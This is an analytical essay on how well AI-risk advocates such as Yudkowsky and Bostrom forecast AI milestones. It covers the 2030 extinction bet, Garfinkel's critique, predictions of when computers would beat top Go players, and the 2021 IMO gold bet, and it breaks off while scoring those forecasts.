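Yudkowsky's best-known bet has a deadline of 1 January 2030. In January 2017, Caplan, an economist who thought the danger fanciful, paid him $100 (Caplan, 2017). Yudkowsky must return $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI outside human control hasn't ended the world before the deadline. Caplan wins if any biological humans are still walking around on Earth on that date.

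Taken purely as a financial deal, the bet implies that Yudkowsky saw some chance of doom only if he expected a real return below about 5.5% a year, the rate needed to double $100 in 13 years. At a real return of 2%, a promise to pay $200 in 2030 costs about $155 in 2017, so accepting $100 for it makes sense only for someone who sees at least a 35% chance of never having to pay. Caplan said he was mostly betting that interest rates would stay low, and one of his commenters asked how the deal differed from an ordinary loan.

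The stake was very small, and Yudkowsky treated the bet as more than a financial deal. In the comments, he explained that he had lost two bets of several thousand dollars in 2016, while Caplan had won all of his. He joked about exploiting Caplan's luck by having him bet on the world's survival, and stressed that the bet "does not necessarily represent a strong epistemic stance". He said readers could infer only that, when he imagined what to ask of Caplan's luck, survival until 2030 had seemed the most he could reasonably request. That suggests he thought extinction by 2030 was a real possibility, but it doesn't show how probable he thought it was.

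The bet is about extinction, so Yudkowsky could lose it even if human-level AI arrives in 2028. Caplan later reported in *Another End-of-the-World Bet* that for years nobody else tried to make the same bet with him, until Greg Colburn did.

In December 2021 Yudkowsky came close to giving a median. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, his attack on Cotra's method, he wrote that he considered naming particular years harmful to clear thinking, but conceded that his behaviour seemed to reveal a distribution with a median "well before 2050". That could mean 2030 or 2040, but either is earlier than Cotra's own median of about 2050 and the median of about 2061 from researchers surveyed in 2016. Of his statements after 2002 discussed here, this is the only one that gives some indication of his median for the arrival of AGI.

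On Twitter, two days after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, Yudkowsky guessed that scaling up ChatGPT would not be enough for AGI and that AGI would take "surprisingly long from here". He added that parents conceiving a child that day might have "a fair chance" of the child living to see kindergarten, which would be in about 2028. He offered the kindergarten remark as an illustration of slow progress, though people often quote it as a forecast of doom by 2028. "A fair chance" of surviving until then is compatible with a wide range of dates for AGI.

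In March 2023 he published an article describing two parents' grief that their daughter, who had just lost her first tooth, might not get to grow up. He has also bet on the prediction site Manifold that AI will wipe out humanity by 2030, at prices up to 40%. A forum commenter used all these clues to estimate a median of 2029, with very wide uncertainty on either side.

The commenter inferred that date, which Yudkowsky never gave. If he really thought AI had a 40% chance of causing extinction by 2030, he must have thought AGI was at least that likely by then, which would make a median around 2030 plausible. But a trader who expects to be dead if he is right can't collect his winnings, so the price he accepts is a poor measure of his beliefs.

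### Garfinkel's criticism

By 2022 Yudkowsky was saying publicly that AI was virtually certain to kill everyone. In *On Deference and Yudkowsky’s AI Risk Estimates*, Garfinkel warned against relying on that estimate. He argued that Yudkowsky had a mixed forecasting record at best and tended to hold dramatic views with too much confidence.

Only two of Garfinkel's six examples are dates that Yudkowsky got wrong. Yudkowsky expected nanotechnology by 2010, and he expected his team to build AI by about the same year. Garfinkel called these the fairly clear-cut cases. The third example comes from the debate with Hanson, where Yudkowsky expected a few programmers in a basement, with little computing power, to find some deep insights and write an AI that could improve itself. Modern AI has needed enormous amounts of computation and data. The fourth and fifth concern arguments about risk that Yudkowsky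 treated as stronger than they were, and the sixth is that he had never publicly taken the earlier misses into account.

The third example contains no date, but it matters for timelines. Someone who thinks AI needs only a few insights has to allow that it could come at any time, because nobody can predict when an insight will come. If they think it needs vast computing power instead, they can at least estimate when that will be affordable, as Cotra did and Bostrom tried to do in 1998.

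One reply is that Yudkowsky was very young, about 20 in 1999 and 22 when he repeated the range of 2005 to 2020 on the mailing list. Garfinkel granted that the nanotechnology example might be unfair for this reason, but he didn't think 20 was all that young, and he expected people's habits of thought at that age to persist. He also pointed out that the old belief closely resembled the new one, since in both cases Yudkowsky was unusually confident that an emerging technology would soon bring disaster.

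Yudkowsky had also disowned the early work. He told readers to treat anything he wrote in 2001 or earlier as the work of a different person with the same name, and Garfinkel mentions a similar disavowal of everything before 2003. Only the second disavowal covers the January 2002 message. Garfinkel answered that Yudkowsky, in writing about his early mistakes, explains why he took so long to see that AI would be dangerous but doesn't discuss why his dates were wrong. That distinction is fair, because a person can retract a plan to build AI quickly and keep the habit of mind that made the plan look feasible.

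The objection to the choice of examples is harder to answer. Garfinkel admitted that he had picked failures and that a full review would surely make Yudkowsky look better. He defended this by saying that many people already held Yudkowsky in very high regard and that Yudkowsky often drew attention to his own successes. A commenter thought the method was wrong, because anyone who makes large claims in a new field will have some bad misses, and people who never commit themselves have no record to attack. The commenter agreed that Yudkowsky tends to be overconfident, but preferred to correct for this and still take his ideas seriously. Garfinkel replied that being an original thinker and giving reliable probabilities are different skills. He later wrote that if he redid the post, he would either drop his overall claim about deference or defend it more explicitly.

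Garfinkel shows that around 2000 Yudkowsky expected transformative technologies far too soon and was too sure of it. He gave a likely range of eight years for an unprecedented event, and nothing resembling it happened in that time, which is a bad miss at any age. But the two failed dates come from the same few years and the same picture of the future, so they count as little more than one failure. They give some reason to distrust his later dates, but less than misses from 2005, 2010 and 2015 would have. There were no such misses because he had mostly stopped naming years.

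The Yudkowsky forecasts that Garfinkel cites are much weaker evidence about the advocates as a group, because Garfinkel wrote about only one person and chose his worst forecasts. Bostrom, who with Yudkowsky did most to spread the concern, had by 2008 put the odds of superintelligence by 2033 at less than even. Yudkowsky's dates may still have influenced others indirectly, because fear that nanotechnology would arrive soon helped lead to the founding of his institute.

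### Which dates have passed

The table lists the statements and their status as of October 2026. Human-level AI, as the surveys define it, has not arrived, because no machine can yet do every task better and more cheaply than people.

| Speaker | Year | Date given | Wording or form | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 1965 | By 2000 | "more probable than not" | Failed |
| Vinge | 1993 | 2005–2030 | "surprised" if earlier or later | Open |
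| Bostrom | 1998 | By about 2033 | "the case for believing" | Open |
| Yudkowsky | 2000 | 2010, ideally 2005 | A target | Missed |
| Bostrom | 2000 | By 2050 | "might well appear" | Open |
| Yudkowsky | 2001 | 2005–2020 | "probably around 2008 or 2010" | Failed |
| Yudkowsky | 2002 | 2005–2020 | "more likely range being 2008-2015" | Failed |
| Bostrom | 2008 | Probably not by 2033 | "less than a 50% probability" | Open |
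| Legg | 2009 | Peak 2025, mean 2028 | A probability curve | Peak passed, mean open |
| Muehlhauser and Salamon | 2012 | Before 2100 | A substantial chance | Open |
| Muehlhauser | 2013 | None | Not confident of under 30 or over 100 years | Open |
| Bostrom | 2014 | More than 10% after 2075 | Comment on a survey | Open |
| Yudkowsky | 2017 | World's end before 2030 | A bet that began as a joke | Open |
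| Yudkowsky | 2021 | "well before 2050" | His reading of his own behaviour | Open |
| Yudkowsky | 2022 | About 2028 | A remark about kindergarten | Open |

Yudkowsky's failed forecast reflects much worse on his judgement than Good's does. Good said only that his machine was more likely than not to be built by his date, and a perfectly calibrated person who says that about many events will be wrong up to half the time. Yudkowsky had widened his range until anything outside it seemed unlikely.

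Parts of Bostrom's 1998 argument can already be checked. His hardware predictions, which he extrapolated from a trend, were right. IBM's Blue Gene/L had passed Moravec's figure for the brain by October 2005, and the American supercomputer Summit passed 10¹⁷ operations per second in 2018, both within the time he predicted. His guess about neuroscience was poor. Nobody in 2012 understood the brain well enough to copy its principles, and developers have since made progress mainly with backpropagation, a training method that Bostrom thought scaled poorly.

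Six of the fifteen statements in the table are Yudkowsky's, so counting people is clearer than counting statements, which would weight his views heavily. Good, Vinge, Yudkowsky and Legg each gave a date or a fairly narrow range, and all four were earlier than the nearest available comparison, though Vinge only slightly. Bostrom, Muehlhauser and Salamon gave wide ranges or one-sided bounds that are compatible with the experts' median. Nobody in the table clearly expected human-level AI later than other researchers did.

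The table therefore leans toward early dates, but it consists of statements that people remembered and repeated, and a bold early date is easier to remember than a vague one. For example, the usual lists of advocates' predictions omit Armstrong's forecast of 2207.

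## When would a program beat the best Go players?

It is too early to score most forecasts of human-level AI, but forecasts about the board game Go can already be checked. DeepMind, which Legg co-founded, built AlphaGo, the program that beat one of the world's strongest players in March 2016. Advocates and other computer scientists had both predicted when this would happen, and most of them expected it later.

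### Why Go was hard

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid, trying to enclose territory and capture each other's stones. The rules are simpler than those of chess, but the method that worked for chess failed for Go. A chess program lists the possible moves, the replies to them, and so on, then scores the resulting positions and picks the move that leads to the best one.

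Go has too many possible sequences of moves for a program to check them all. The New York Times article *To Test a Powerful Computer, Play an Ancient Game* (1997) said that players have an average of about 35 possible moves a turn in chess and 200 in Go. Four moves can therefore be played in about 1.5 million ways in chess and 1.6 billion in Go. A Go program as fast as Deep Blue, the IBM machine that had just beaten the world chess champion, would have needed a year and a half to look 14 moves ahead, even if it skipped the obviously bad lines.

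Scoring the positions was harder still. A chess program can start by adding up the pieces, with a pawn worth 1 and a queen worth 9. Go stones are all alike, and a stone's value depends on whether its group will survive. Experts judge this by recognising patterns they can't fully put into words. One of the best programs of 1997 contained about 1,100 patterns and 200 strategic ideas, but an ordinary person could still learn to beat it in a few months.

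Around 2005 programmers found a way to avoid scoring unfinished positions. Schaeffer, Müller and Kishimoto described it in *Go-bot, go* (2014). (This is Martin Müller, not the Müller who surveyed AI researchers with Bostrom.) The program picks a candidate move, plays random moves for both sides until the game ends, and records who won. It repeats this as often as time allows, choosing the moves that have done well more often. If it wins 73% of the random games that follow one move and 54% of those that follow another, the first move is probably better.

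AlphaGo added two neural networks to this search. One proposed promising moves, so the program had fewer to consider, and the other estimated who was winning. DeepMind trained the system on many human games and then had it play against itself.

In October 2015 AlphaGo won all five formal games against Fan Hui, the European champion, though Fan won two of five faster, informal games. DeepMind announced this in late January 2016 (Silver and Hassabis, 2016, *AlphaGo*). According to Wikipedia's *Computer Go*, AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol by four games to one in March 2016 and beat Ke Jie, then ranked first in the world, in May 2017. Grace (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, takes 2017 as the date when programs reached the level of the best human. A forecast of 2016 or 2017 was therefore about right.

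### What computer scientists expected

The most famous forecast came from Piet Hut, an astrophysicist who enjoyed Go but was neither an AI researcher nor an AI-risk advocate. He told the New York Times in 1997 that it might be "a hundred years before a computer beats humans at Go", or even longer. The reporter seems to have agreed, joking that programmers hoped the sponsor of a $1.4 million prize for beating a champion would extend its 2000 deadline by another century or two.

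A better-qualified group answered the question in June 2012, at an Association for Computing Machinery conference for the centenary of Alan Turing's birth. The organisers expected 33 winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour. During a panel, someone asked Ken Thompson, a co-creator of Unix and a pioneer of computer chess, when computers would beat people at Go. After he replied, the moderator asked for a show of hands, starting at about 90 years and going down ten years at a time. A reasonable number of people chose ten years. Only one man chose less than ten, and people laughed when he stood up. AlphaGo beat Lee less than four years later.

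The vote looks embarrassing, but there are several reasons not to read much into it:

- Thompson had primed the audience. He told them about a computer chess championship around 1980 where everyone but him had been far too optimistic about when a program would beat the world champion. He didn't dwell on his own forecast for chess, which was 2011, 14 years too late.
- The options were ambiguous. Some people seem to have understood "90 years" as "within 90 years", in which case raising a hand was correct. Others may have raised a hand at "10 years" to mean "within ten", then lowered it at "less than 10" because they thought the moderator now meant very soon.
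- The opponent was unclear too, since programs were already beating good amateurs in 2012.
- Many people never raised a hand. They may have thought it would take more than a century, or just not wanted to guess in public.
- Starting with a high number and counting down tends to push answers up.

The guests included AI researchers such as Minsky and Judea Pearl, but also people like Donald Knuth and Vint Cerf, who were famous for other kinds of computer science. The vote therefore shows that a distinguished audience found it funny to expect success within ten years, but it doesn't provide a median date for AI researchers. The man who got it right cited progress in the analysis of facial expressions, not the strength of Go programs.

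Go programmers were cautious as well. Schaeffer, Müller and Kishimoto had worked on Fuego, which in 2009 beat a top professional on a small 9-by-9 board. In July 2014 they rated the best programs as strong amateurs on the full board and wrote that progress had slowed over the previous few years. They believed programs would "eventually" match the best humans but gave no date.

Rémi Coulom, who wrote the leading program Crazy Stone, told *Wired* that beating the best players would take another decade or so. After AlphaGo's victory, people at DeepMind and elsewhere cited such remarks to show how surprising it was. Brundage (2016), in *AlphaGo and AI Progress*, objected that nobody had polled experts rigorously and that the pessimistic quotations were cherry-picked. In early 2015 he had asked Michael Bowling, whose program had essentially solved a form of poker, how long superhuman Go would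 take, and Bowling had said five years at most. At a meeting of game-AI experts around the same time, people generally agreed that Google or another large company could speed up progress by making a serious effort. Brundage reported both after AlphaGo had beaten Fan, so he may have been selective too, but they show that experts disagreed.

Other researchers said after the news that they were surprised. *Are Humans Dethroned in Go* (Conn 2016) quotes Francesca Rossi of IBM saying of AI researchers that "we did not expect this to happen so soon". Stuart Russell was impressed but noted that the world's best players were considerably stronger than Fan, and he wouldn't predict with confidence that humans would stay ahead much longer. None of them had put a date on record beforehand, so their reactions suggest they expected it later but don't show by how much.

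The 2016 survey by Grace and colleagues doesn't fill this gap. They sent it in May and June, after Lee's defeat, and asked about the harder task of beating the best players after training on only as many games as those players had played.

### The trend in Go ratings

MIRI had published data that pointed to roughly the right date. On 2 August 2013, it released *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, a report it had commissioned from Katja Grace, then a visiting researcher (MIRI 2013). Grace collected tournament results and online ratings, and found that Go programs were improving by about one stone a year.

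Go players measure differences in skill by the number of extra stones a weaker player starts with on the board as a handicap. Among amateurs, one grade is worth about one stone. Strong amateurs hold dan grades, which run from 1 to about 7. Professionals have their own dan grades, from 1 to 9, which are much closer together in skill.

Several sources supported Grace's figure. A version of the program Zen had gained nearly one dan a year on an online Go server since 2009. Up to 2000, programs playing in a series of contests against young Taiwanese players had improved by slightly less than a stone a year, but unevenly. The handicap they needed fell from 17 stones to 13 in one year and didn't fall at all in three other years.

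Grace's pages on Go don't say when programs would overtake the best humans, but a reader could have worked it out. In June 2012 Zen was rated 5 dan. computer-go.info's *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs* treats a professional 1 dan as equal to an amateur of 6⅓ dan and each further professional grade as a third of a stone. The best professionals, at 9 dan, are eight grades higher:

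6⅓ + (8 × ⅓) = 9 amateur dan

Zen was therefore 9 − 5 = 4 stones below the best players. At one stone a year it would catch up in 2016, or in 2017 if the true gap was closer to five stones. Rating systems differ, so either rating could be off by a stone or two, which would move the date by a year or two. In March 2012 Zen beat one of the world's best players with a four-stone handicap, which suggests that the estimated gap was about right.

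The Go programmer Hiroshi Yamashita had already extrapolated the trend in 2011. He predicted that programs would overtake humans in 2015, one year before they did.

He might have given a later date if he had repeated the exercise in 2014, because the programs' best ratings were rising more slowly. By then Crazy Stone had beaten a top professional with a four-stone handicap, the same as Zen had needed two years earlier. The website computer-go.info counts a four-stone handicap as worth three and a half stones, which would put Crazy Stone at about 5½ dan. The table shows how much the answer depends on the starting year and the assumed rate.

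| Starting point | Program's level | Gap to the best players | Gain per year | Program catches up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2012 | 5 dan | 4 stones | 1 stone | 2016 |
| June 2012 | 5 dan | 5 stones | 1 stone | 2017 |
| July 2014 | 5½ dan | 3½ stones | 1 stone | 2018 |
| July 2014 | 5½ dan | 3½ stones | ½ stone | 2021 |

Even the slowest of these dates is earlier than Coulom's.

### Was AlphaGo ahead of the trend?

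Brundage published his analysis the day before the match with Lee. He thought AlphaGo might be a few years ahead of what the ratings suggested, but he attributed much of the difference to money and people. Each earlier program was the work of one or two programmers or a small university group, and he found none that ran on more than about 36 ordinary processors. DeepMind had a team of 15 to 20, and its largest version of AlphaGo used 1,920 ordinary processors and 280 graphics processors.

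In DeepMind's tests, AlphaGo's strength depended heavily on its hardware. With 48 ordinary processors and one graphics processor, it was only slightly stronger than Crazy Stone and Zen. Running the same algorithms on more hardware raised its Elo rating from about 2,200 to well over 3,000, which took it from amateur to professional level. The gap between two players' Elo ratings predicts how often the stronger one wins. Brundage extended the relationship between hardware and rating to the longer thinking times of the coming match and estimated a rating of about 3,500, close to Lee's. He gave AlphaGo a very good chance of winning.

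Rival programs that used neural networks were improving quickly too. One by two Facebook researchers had gained two or three dan in a few months, and an experimental version of Zen had briefly reached 7 dan in January 2016. Brundage concluded that AlphaGo was not obviously ahead of a trend adjusted for effort, data and hardware.

That adjustment helps explain the result, but a forecaster in 2012 couldn't have made it without knowing that Google would buy DeepMind and put a large team on Go. The simple extrapolation assumed that small teams would keep improving at the same rate. Instead, their progress slowed and then a rich company joined in, and the two surprises roughly cancelled out. The extrapolation was a sensible method, but its accuracy was partly luck.

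The argument resumed in September 2021, in an online discussion between Yudkowsky, Cotra and the AI-safety researcher Paul Christiano. Christiano thought Yudkowsky was exaggerating the jump. He estimated that programs had reached 4 or 5 dan in 2012, and that the AlphaGo that beat Fan about four years later was 4 or 5 stones stronger, with one of those stones due to extra computation during play. That is close to a stone a year. Reaching Lee's level took another stone or two, which DeepMind could gain with more computation.

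Yudkowsky suspected that someone had searched for a measure that made past progress look smooth. He thought going from amateur 5 dan to professional 9 dan in four years was an enormous leap, and he doubted that the programs of 2012 had deserved their 5-dan rating. Christiano replied that by a "stone" he meant only a fixed number of Elo points, and that his graph of Go progress dated from before AlphaGo.

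Christiano conceded more about the progress that came next. DeepMind's best system of 2017 was about 3,200 Elo points above the programs of 2012. At the old rate of roughly 200 points a year, that gain would have taken 16 years instead of five. Christiano first estimated that the system was about five years ahead of schedule, but he revised this to about ten after allowing for better hardware and inflated ratings.

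Both of them had a point, since programs reached the level of the best humans close to the date the old trend implied, then went far beyond it. Only the date matters for judging who forecast Go well, and Christiano's calculation convincingly shows that AlphaGo was at most a year or two ahead of that trend.

### What the advocates expected

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom noted that amateur-level Go programs had been improving by about one dan a year, and wrote that if this continued they might beat the world champion in about a decade. That implies a date around 2024, eight years after it actually happened, although he only said "might".

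His rate of improvement matches Grace's, so he must have assumed a much larger gap. He didn't explain how he got a decade, but he may have counted each professional grade as a full step. A program at 5½ dan would then have been 1½ steps from the top amateur grade and another nine from the top professional one, which would take 10½ years at one step a year. Counting each professional grade as a third of a stone reduces that to three and a half years.

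In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, Yudkowsky (2017) admitted that he wouldn't have predicted AlphaGo and had "lost money betting against the speed of its capability gains". He didn't give the date he had expected or the terms of the bet.

Yudkowsky later recalled that he had bet along with the superforecasters, who he remembered giving AlphaGo about a 20% chance of beating Lee. Someone then checked two public forecasting sites and found that on the eve of the match the combined forecast was 65% on Good Judgment Open and 64% on Metaculus, both fairly stable since early February. Yudkowsky replied that anyone could forecast on those sites, and that he had meant the superforecasters. He may be right about them, but the public forecasters at least had taken the news about Fan seriously.

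Before that news, forecasters on Metaculus gave about a 20% chance that a program would beat a top player during 2016. This was a reasonable figure for a single year, since someone who expected success in 2017 or 2018 could have given the same answer.

People also disagree about how surprised MIRI's staff were. The evidence consists of recollections that people posted on LessWrong years later:

- A commenter known as Gears said that everyone around MIRI had seemed surprised that it happened in the 2010s, not in the 2020s or 2030s. When asked what this was based on, Gears couldn't remember.
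- Another commenter had been in MIRI's office the week the news came out and had listened to Yudkowsky, Salamon and others discuss it. This person remembered no shock. The mood was that AlphaGo was the kind of thing they had been warning about, even though they hadn't predicted it specifically.
- A third thought that AlphaGo's early arrival had been an important update for Yudkowsky and many others at MIRI. Some things about AlphaGo had matched their expectations, but the timing had not.

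These accounts are more compatible than they first seem. MIRI's staff had long argued that AI could improve suddenly, so a sudden improvement in Go would have felt familiar even to someone who hadn't expected it until 2025. Yudkowsky's lost bet, which he wrote about only a year and a half after the match, supports the third account. MIRI had published Grace's figures in 2013, but apparently few people there had used them to estimate when a program would beat the best players.

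Gears claimed to have predicted AlphaGo, but had expected it in November 2016, about ten months after the news came out. Gears cited no written record of the prediction from the time, and also admitted to losing a bet on the match by expecting Lee to win.

Some advocates may not have overestimated how long it would take. DeepMind, Legg's company, built the program and is unlikely to have assigned so many people to Go if its leaders had thought success was ten years away. But those leaders knew about their own project, which outsiders didn't, and Legg doesn't seem to have left a dated public forecast.

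### How the groups compare

The table leaves out people who only described their surprise afterwards. It measures errors from the match with Lee in March 2016.

| Who | When | Expected date | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hut, astrophysicist | 1997 | About 2097 or later | At least 81 years late |
| Yamashita, Go programmer | 2011 | 2015 | 1 year early |
| Turing centenary audience | 2012 | Mostly 2022 or later | At least 6 years late, if they meant it literally |
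| Bostrom, advocate | 2014 | About 2024 | 8 years late |
| Schaeffer and colleagues, Go programmers | 2014 | "Eventually" | No date to check |
| Bowling, games researcher | 2015 | By 2020 | Correct |
| Yudkowsky, advocate | Before the match | Unknown, but he bet against AlphaGo's progress | Late |

Bostrom's estimate was about the same as Coulom's, and nothing here suggests that advocates expected a Go victory earlier than computer scientists did. If advocates generally expected AI advances sooner than other researchers, as is commonly claimed, Bostrom and Yudkowsky should have been too early about Go, or at least less late than others, but they were late in much the same way.

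The best forecast came from someone who followed the ratings and extended the trend. Expertise alone was not enough, since Coulom had written one of the strongest programs in the world and his forecast was still off by years. Knowing the rate of improvement, as Bostrom did, was not enough either, because a good forecast also needed an accurate estimate of how far programs still had to go.

These forecasts come from only a handful of people and concern one event, so they are weak evidence about who was right about human-level AI. Forecasts for other games have gone wrong in the opposite direction. In 1957 Herbert Simon predicted that a computer would beat the best chess players within ten years, and it took 40. Someone who judged AI researchers by chess alone would have concluded that they were far too optimistic.

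Go also had advantages that human-level AI lacks. It has fixed rules and a clear winner, and a program can practise by playing millions of games against itself. Decades of ratings showed how strong programs were and how far they had to go. General intelligence has no comparable scale, so the method that worked best for Go is hard to apply. Brundage made the related point that, with AlphaGo, researchers had found general methods for building narrow systems but had not built a general one.

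The link between Go and human-level AI was also weaker than people had assumed. The New York Times wrote in 1997 that a victory over a Go champion would show that AI was becoming as good as human intelligence. Ten years after Lee's defeat, human-level AI as the surveys define it still hasn't arrived, so someone whose Go forecast was wrong by 80 years could still have been roughly right about human-level AI.

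### What advocates concluded from AlphaGo

AlphaGo seems to have affected advocates' timelines. Estimates at MIRI and FHI had become noticeably shorter by 2017, and MacAskill remembered DeepMind's game-playing programs as one of the things that unsettled people. It is hard to tell how much of the change was due to Go, because nobody appears to have published estimates from just before and just after the match.

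Yudkowsky's own published argument was about speed. In October 2017 DeepMind presented AlphaGo Zero, which learned without human games and reached a superhuman level after three days of playing against itself. During the match with Lee, DeepMind's chief executive, Hassabis, had guessed that learning from scratch might take a few months. Yudkowsky took the result as support for his side of the 2008 debate with Hanson. He thought Hanson had expected accumulated human knowledge to limit how fast AI could improve, and that AlphaGo Zero had improved by learning without the centuries of it that players had built up. In two years, programs had gone from never seriously threatening a professional to being so strong that DeepMind was losing interest in the game. Yudkowsky conceded that Go is a closed system and that AlphaGo was not a general AI.

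Some of his readers had drawn nearly the opposite conclusion. In *AlphaGo versus Lee Sedol* (2016), a LessWrong discussion during the match, one commenter wrote that AI research now seemed "more incremental and predictable than we thought", and that a sudden takeoff from somebody's garage probably wasn't the main danger. Another thought Yudkowsky had been wrong to bet against neural networks and asked whether MIRI should change its approach to safety.

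A simple trend had come within a year or two of the right date, which supports the commenter who found progress predictable. But AlphaGo also gave anyone who, like Yudkowsky, had doubted that neural networks could get this far so soon a good reason to reconsider their timelines. It was evidence that a method already in use was more powerful than they had thought, which should have made human-level AI by 2035 seem somewhat more likely. How much more likely depends on how much of general intelligence resembles Go, and advocates and other researchers disagreed about that as much after the match as before it.

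## When would AI win gold at the Mathematical Olympiad?

Bostrom and Yudkowsky had expected programs to master Go about as late as other people expected. In November 2021 Yudkowsky made a forecast about the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), this time giving a probability in advance. Paul Christiano, who also worries about AI risk, did the same. Superforecasters and AI experts answered much the same question a year later, so these forecasts can be compared more closely than those about Go.

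### The contest and the bet

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is an annual competition for school students. Each country sends a team of six. Over two days, contestants attempt six problems in algebra, combinatorics, geometry and number theory, with four and a half hours for three problems each day. The answers are mostly full proofs, worth up to seven points each. About 8% of contestants win gold (Luong and Lockhart, 2025, *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*). Gold usually takes five complete solutions, but in some years four are enough.

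Yudkowsky and Christiano had been arguing about whether powerful AI would arrive gradually or in a sudden jump. They wanted to find an event on which their predictions differed and that would happen before powerful AI arrived, but they struggled to find one. Yudkowsky named several events that he thought were more likely on Christiano's view than on his own, such as somebody spending $10 trillion to train a single model, but none would settle the disagreement soon.

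They settled on the IMO Grand Challenge, a public challenge to build an AI that wins gold. At the time, forecasters on Metaculus gave this about an 8% chance by 2025, with a median date of 2039. Yudkowsky thought 8% was too low and doubled it to "at least 16%". He said he would have to look into the subject before going any higher.

Christiano had been at the IMO in 2008, and he first thought AI was very unlikely to win gold by 2025, giving it a 4% chance. Then he went through the contests from 2011 to 2020 and considered how a very impressive theorem-proving program would have done. He could imagine it winning gold in two of the ten years, thought four others tough but possible, and considered the remaining four unlikely. He raised his forecast for gold to 8% and kept 4% for a harder event, an AI solving the contest's hardest problem.

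Christiano (2022), in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, published the terms that February. He later added details in a comment on a play-money betting market about the bet, *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*. Together they come to this:

- An AI built before the contest had to reach a gold-medal score in 2022, 2023, 2024 or 2025, within the time limit of 4.5 hours a day.
- It could write its proofs in ordinary language or in a formal language that a computer can check.
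- Only complete solutions counted.
- The developers couldn't adjust the system after seeing the problems, or make a hundred full attempts and report the best.
- They didn't have to release the system, although the Grand Challenge itself required open-source software.

Yudkowsky's forecast was about whether the technical capability would exist by the end of 2025. Christiano said he would have raised his probability to about 10% if developers could attempt the 2025 problems until the end of that year, so the difference in wording was minor.

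No money was at stake, only what Christiano called "epistemic credit", which he measured in bits. The winner's credit is the base-2 logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities that the two men had given to what actually happened:

- If an AI won gold, Yudkowsky would gain log₂(0.16 / 0.08) = 1 bit.
- If none did, Christiano would gain log₂(0.92 / 0.84) ≈ 0.13 bits.

One bit means that someone who trusted both men equally before should now give Yudkowsky twice as much weight. Christiano backed away from recommending this after a commenter objected that it was far too strong for a question neither man had studied carefully.

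### What other people expected

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) asked superforecasters and specialists when an AI would win gold at the Mathematical Olympiad. Hadshar's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* reports that they stopped updating their forecasts on 31 October. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities the forecasters put on gold by July 2025.

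| Forecasters | When | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus community | November 2021 | Open-source AI wins gold by 2025 | About 8%, median 2039 |
| Christiano | November 2021 | AI built before the contest wins gold in 2022–2025 | 8% |
| Yudkowsky | November 2021 | AI is capable of gold by the end of 2025 | 16% |
| Manifold traders | Early 2022 | Christiano or Yudkowsky says that an AI has done it | 40–58% |
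| Superforecasters | October 2022 | AI wins gold by July 2025 | 2.3% |
| AI experts in the same tournament | October 2022 | AI wins gold by July 2025 | 8.6% |
| Metaculus community | Later (undated) | Open-source AI wins gold | Median April 2026 |

Differences in the conditions could affect the forecasts. Requiring open-source software should lower a forecast, since a company might win gold and keep its model private. However, one participant in the 2021 discussion suspected that most Metaculus forecasters hadn't noticed the requirement. Tournament participants were also forecasting a shorter period than Yudkowsky and Christiano, because the 2022 contest was already over, but they had seen another year of progress.

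The Manifold figures come from a very new market. A single trader reported moving the market from 58% down to 40%, so the figures probably reflected the views of only a handful of people.

The median forecast for Metaculus' *When will an open-source AI win a Gold Medal* (2021) later moved from 2039 to April 2026, with half of the probability between February 2025 and March 2028.

Ordinary AI researchers' expectations are harder to determine. One commenter on the bet thought most people in deep learning would put the probability above 16%, while Christiano guessed that most AI academics would agree with him. The tournament's 8.6% fits Christiano's guess, but few of its participants were AI experts, and only nine of those experts answered its question about the date of advanced AI.

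The large surveys don't settle the question either, because they covered other mathematical tasks. *Forecasting AI Progress* asked machine-learning researchers about the Putnam Competition, a contest for university students. In the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, the nearest questions were about research mathematics. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance that AI could prove theorems publishable in top journals within 22 years, or by about 2045, and a 50% chance that it could solve famous open problems within 27 years. A task counted as feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could choose to achieve it in less than a year, which is an easier condition to meet than actually winning a contest.

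### The result

DeepMind came close to gold in 2024, when its systems AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 solved four problems and scored 28 points, enough for silver. Notebookcheck's *Google DeepMind's Gemini earns gold at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad* (2025) explains that these systems needed the problems translated into a formal language and took several days over some solutions. Even a gold score would therefore not have met the bet's time limit.

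Shortly before the 2025 contest, in Australia on 15 and 16 July, Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities?* noted that no AI had yet reached a gold score. On 19 July, OpenAI announced that an experimental language model had reached one, with 35 of 42 points. In the announcement, which the programmer Simon Willison reproduced on his blog, the company also said it wouldn't release anything with that level of mathematical ability for several months.

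Google DeepMind announced the same score two days later for an advanced version of its Gemini model. TweakTown's *Google's Gemini Deep Think AI wins gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad* quotes the IMO's president, Gregor Dolinar, confirming it as "a gold medal score". VentureBeat's *Google DeepMind makes AI history with gold medal win* reports that DeepMind's system was the first to receive an official gold-level grade from the organisers.

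Both models wrote their proofs in ordinary language, and both laboratories said they kept to the contest's time limit. Willison noted that each model solved problems 1 to 5 and failed on problem 6. Five complete solutions earned 35 points, exactly the gold threshold, so the ban on partial credit did not affect the result.

Christiano confirmed that the terms of the bet were met, and the Manifold market resolved to "yes". He was right about the harder event, since neither model solved problem 6. At the 2026 contest in Shanghai, several AI systems got a perfect score of 42, according to *hurtling through 2026* (2026).

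That source also reports that AI agents have recently found formally verified proofs or counterexamples for more than a dozen open questions in mathematics. This makes the surveyed researchers' date of 2045 for publishable theorems look much too late, although a top journal would not publish the answer to every open question.

### Scoring the forecasts

The Brier score, a common way to score a probability, is the square of the difference between the forecast and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A lower score is better. Yudkowsky's score is (0.16 − 1)² = 0.706. The last column of the table shows what each forecaster would have scored if no AI had won gold.

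| Forecaster | Forecast | Brier score | Score without a gold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky | 16% | 0.706 | 0.026 |
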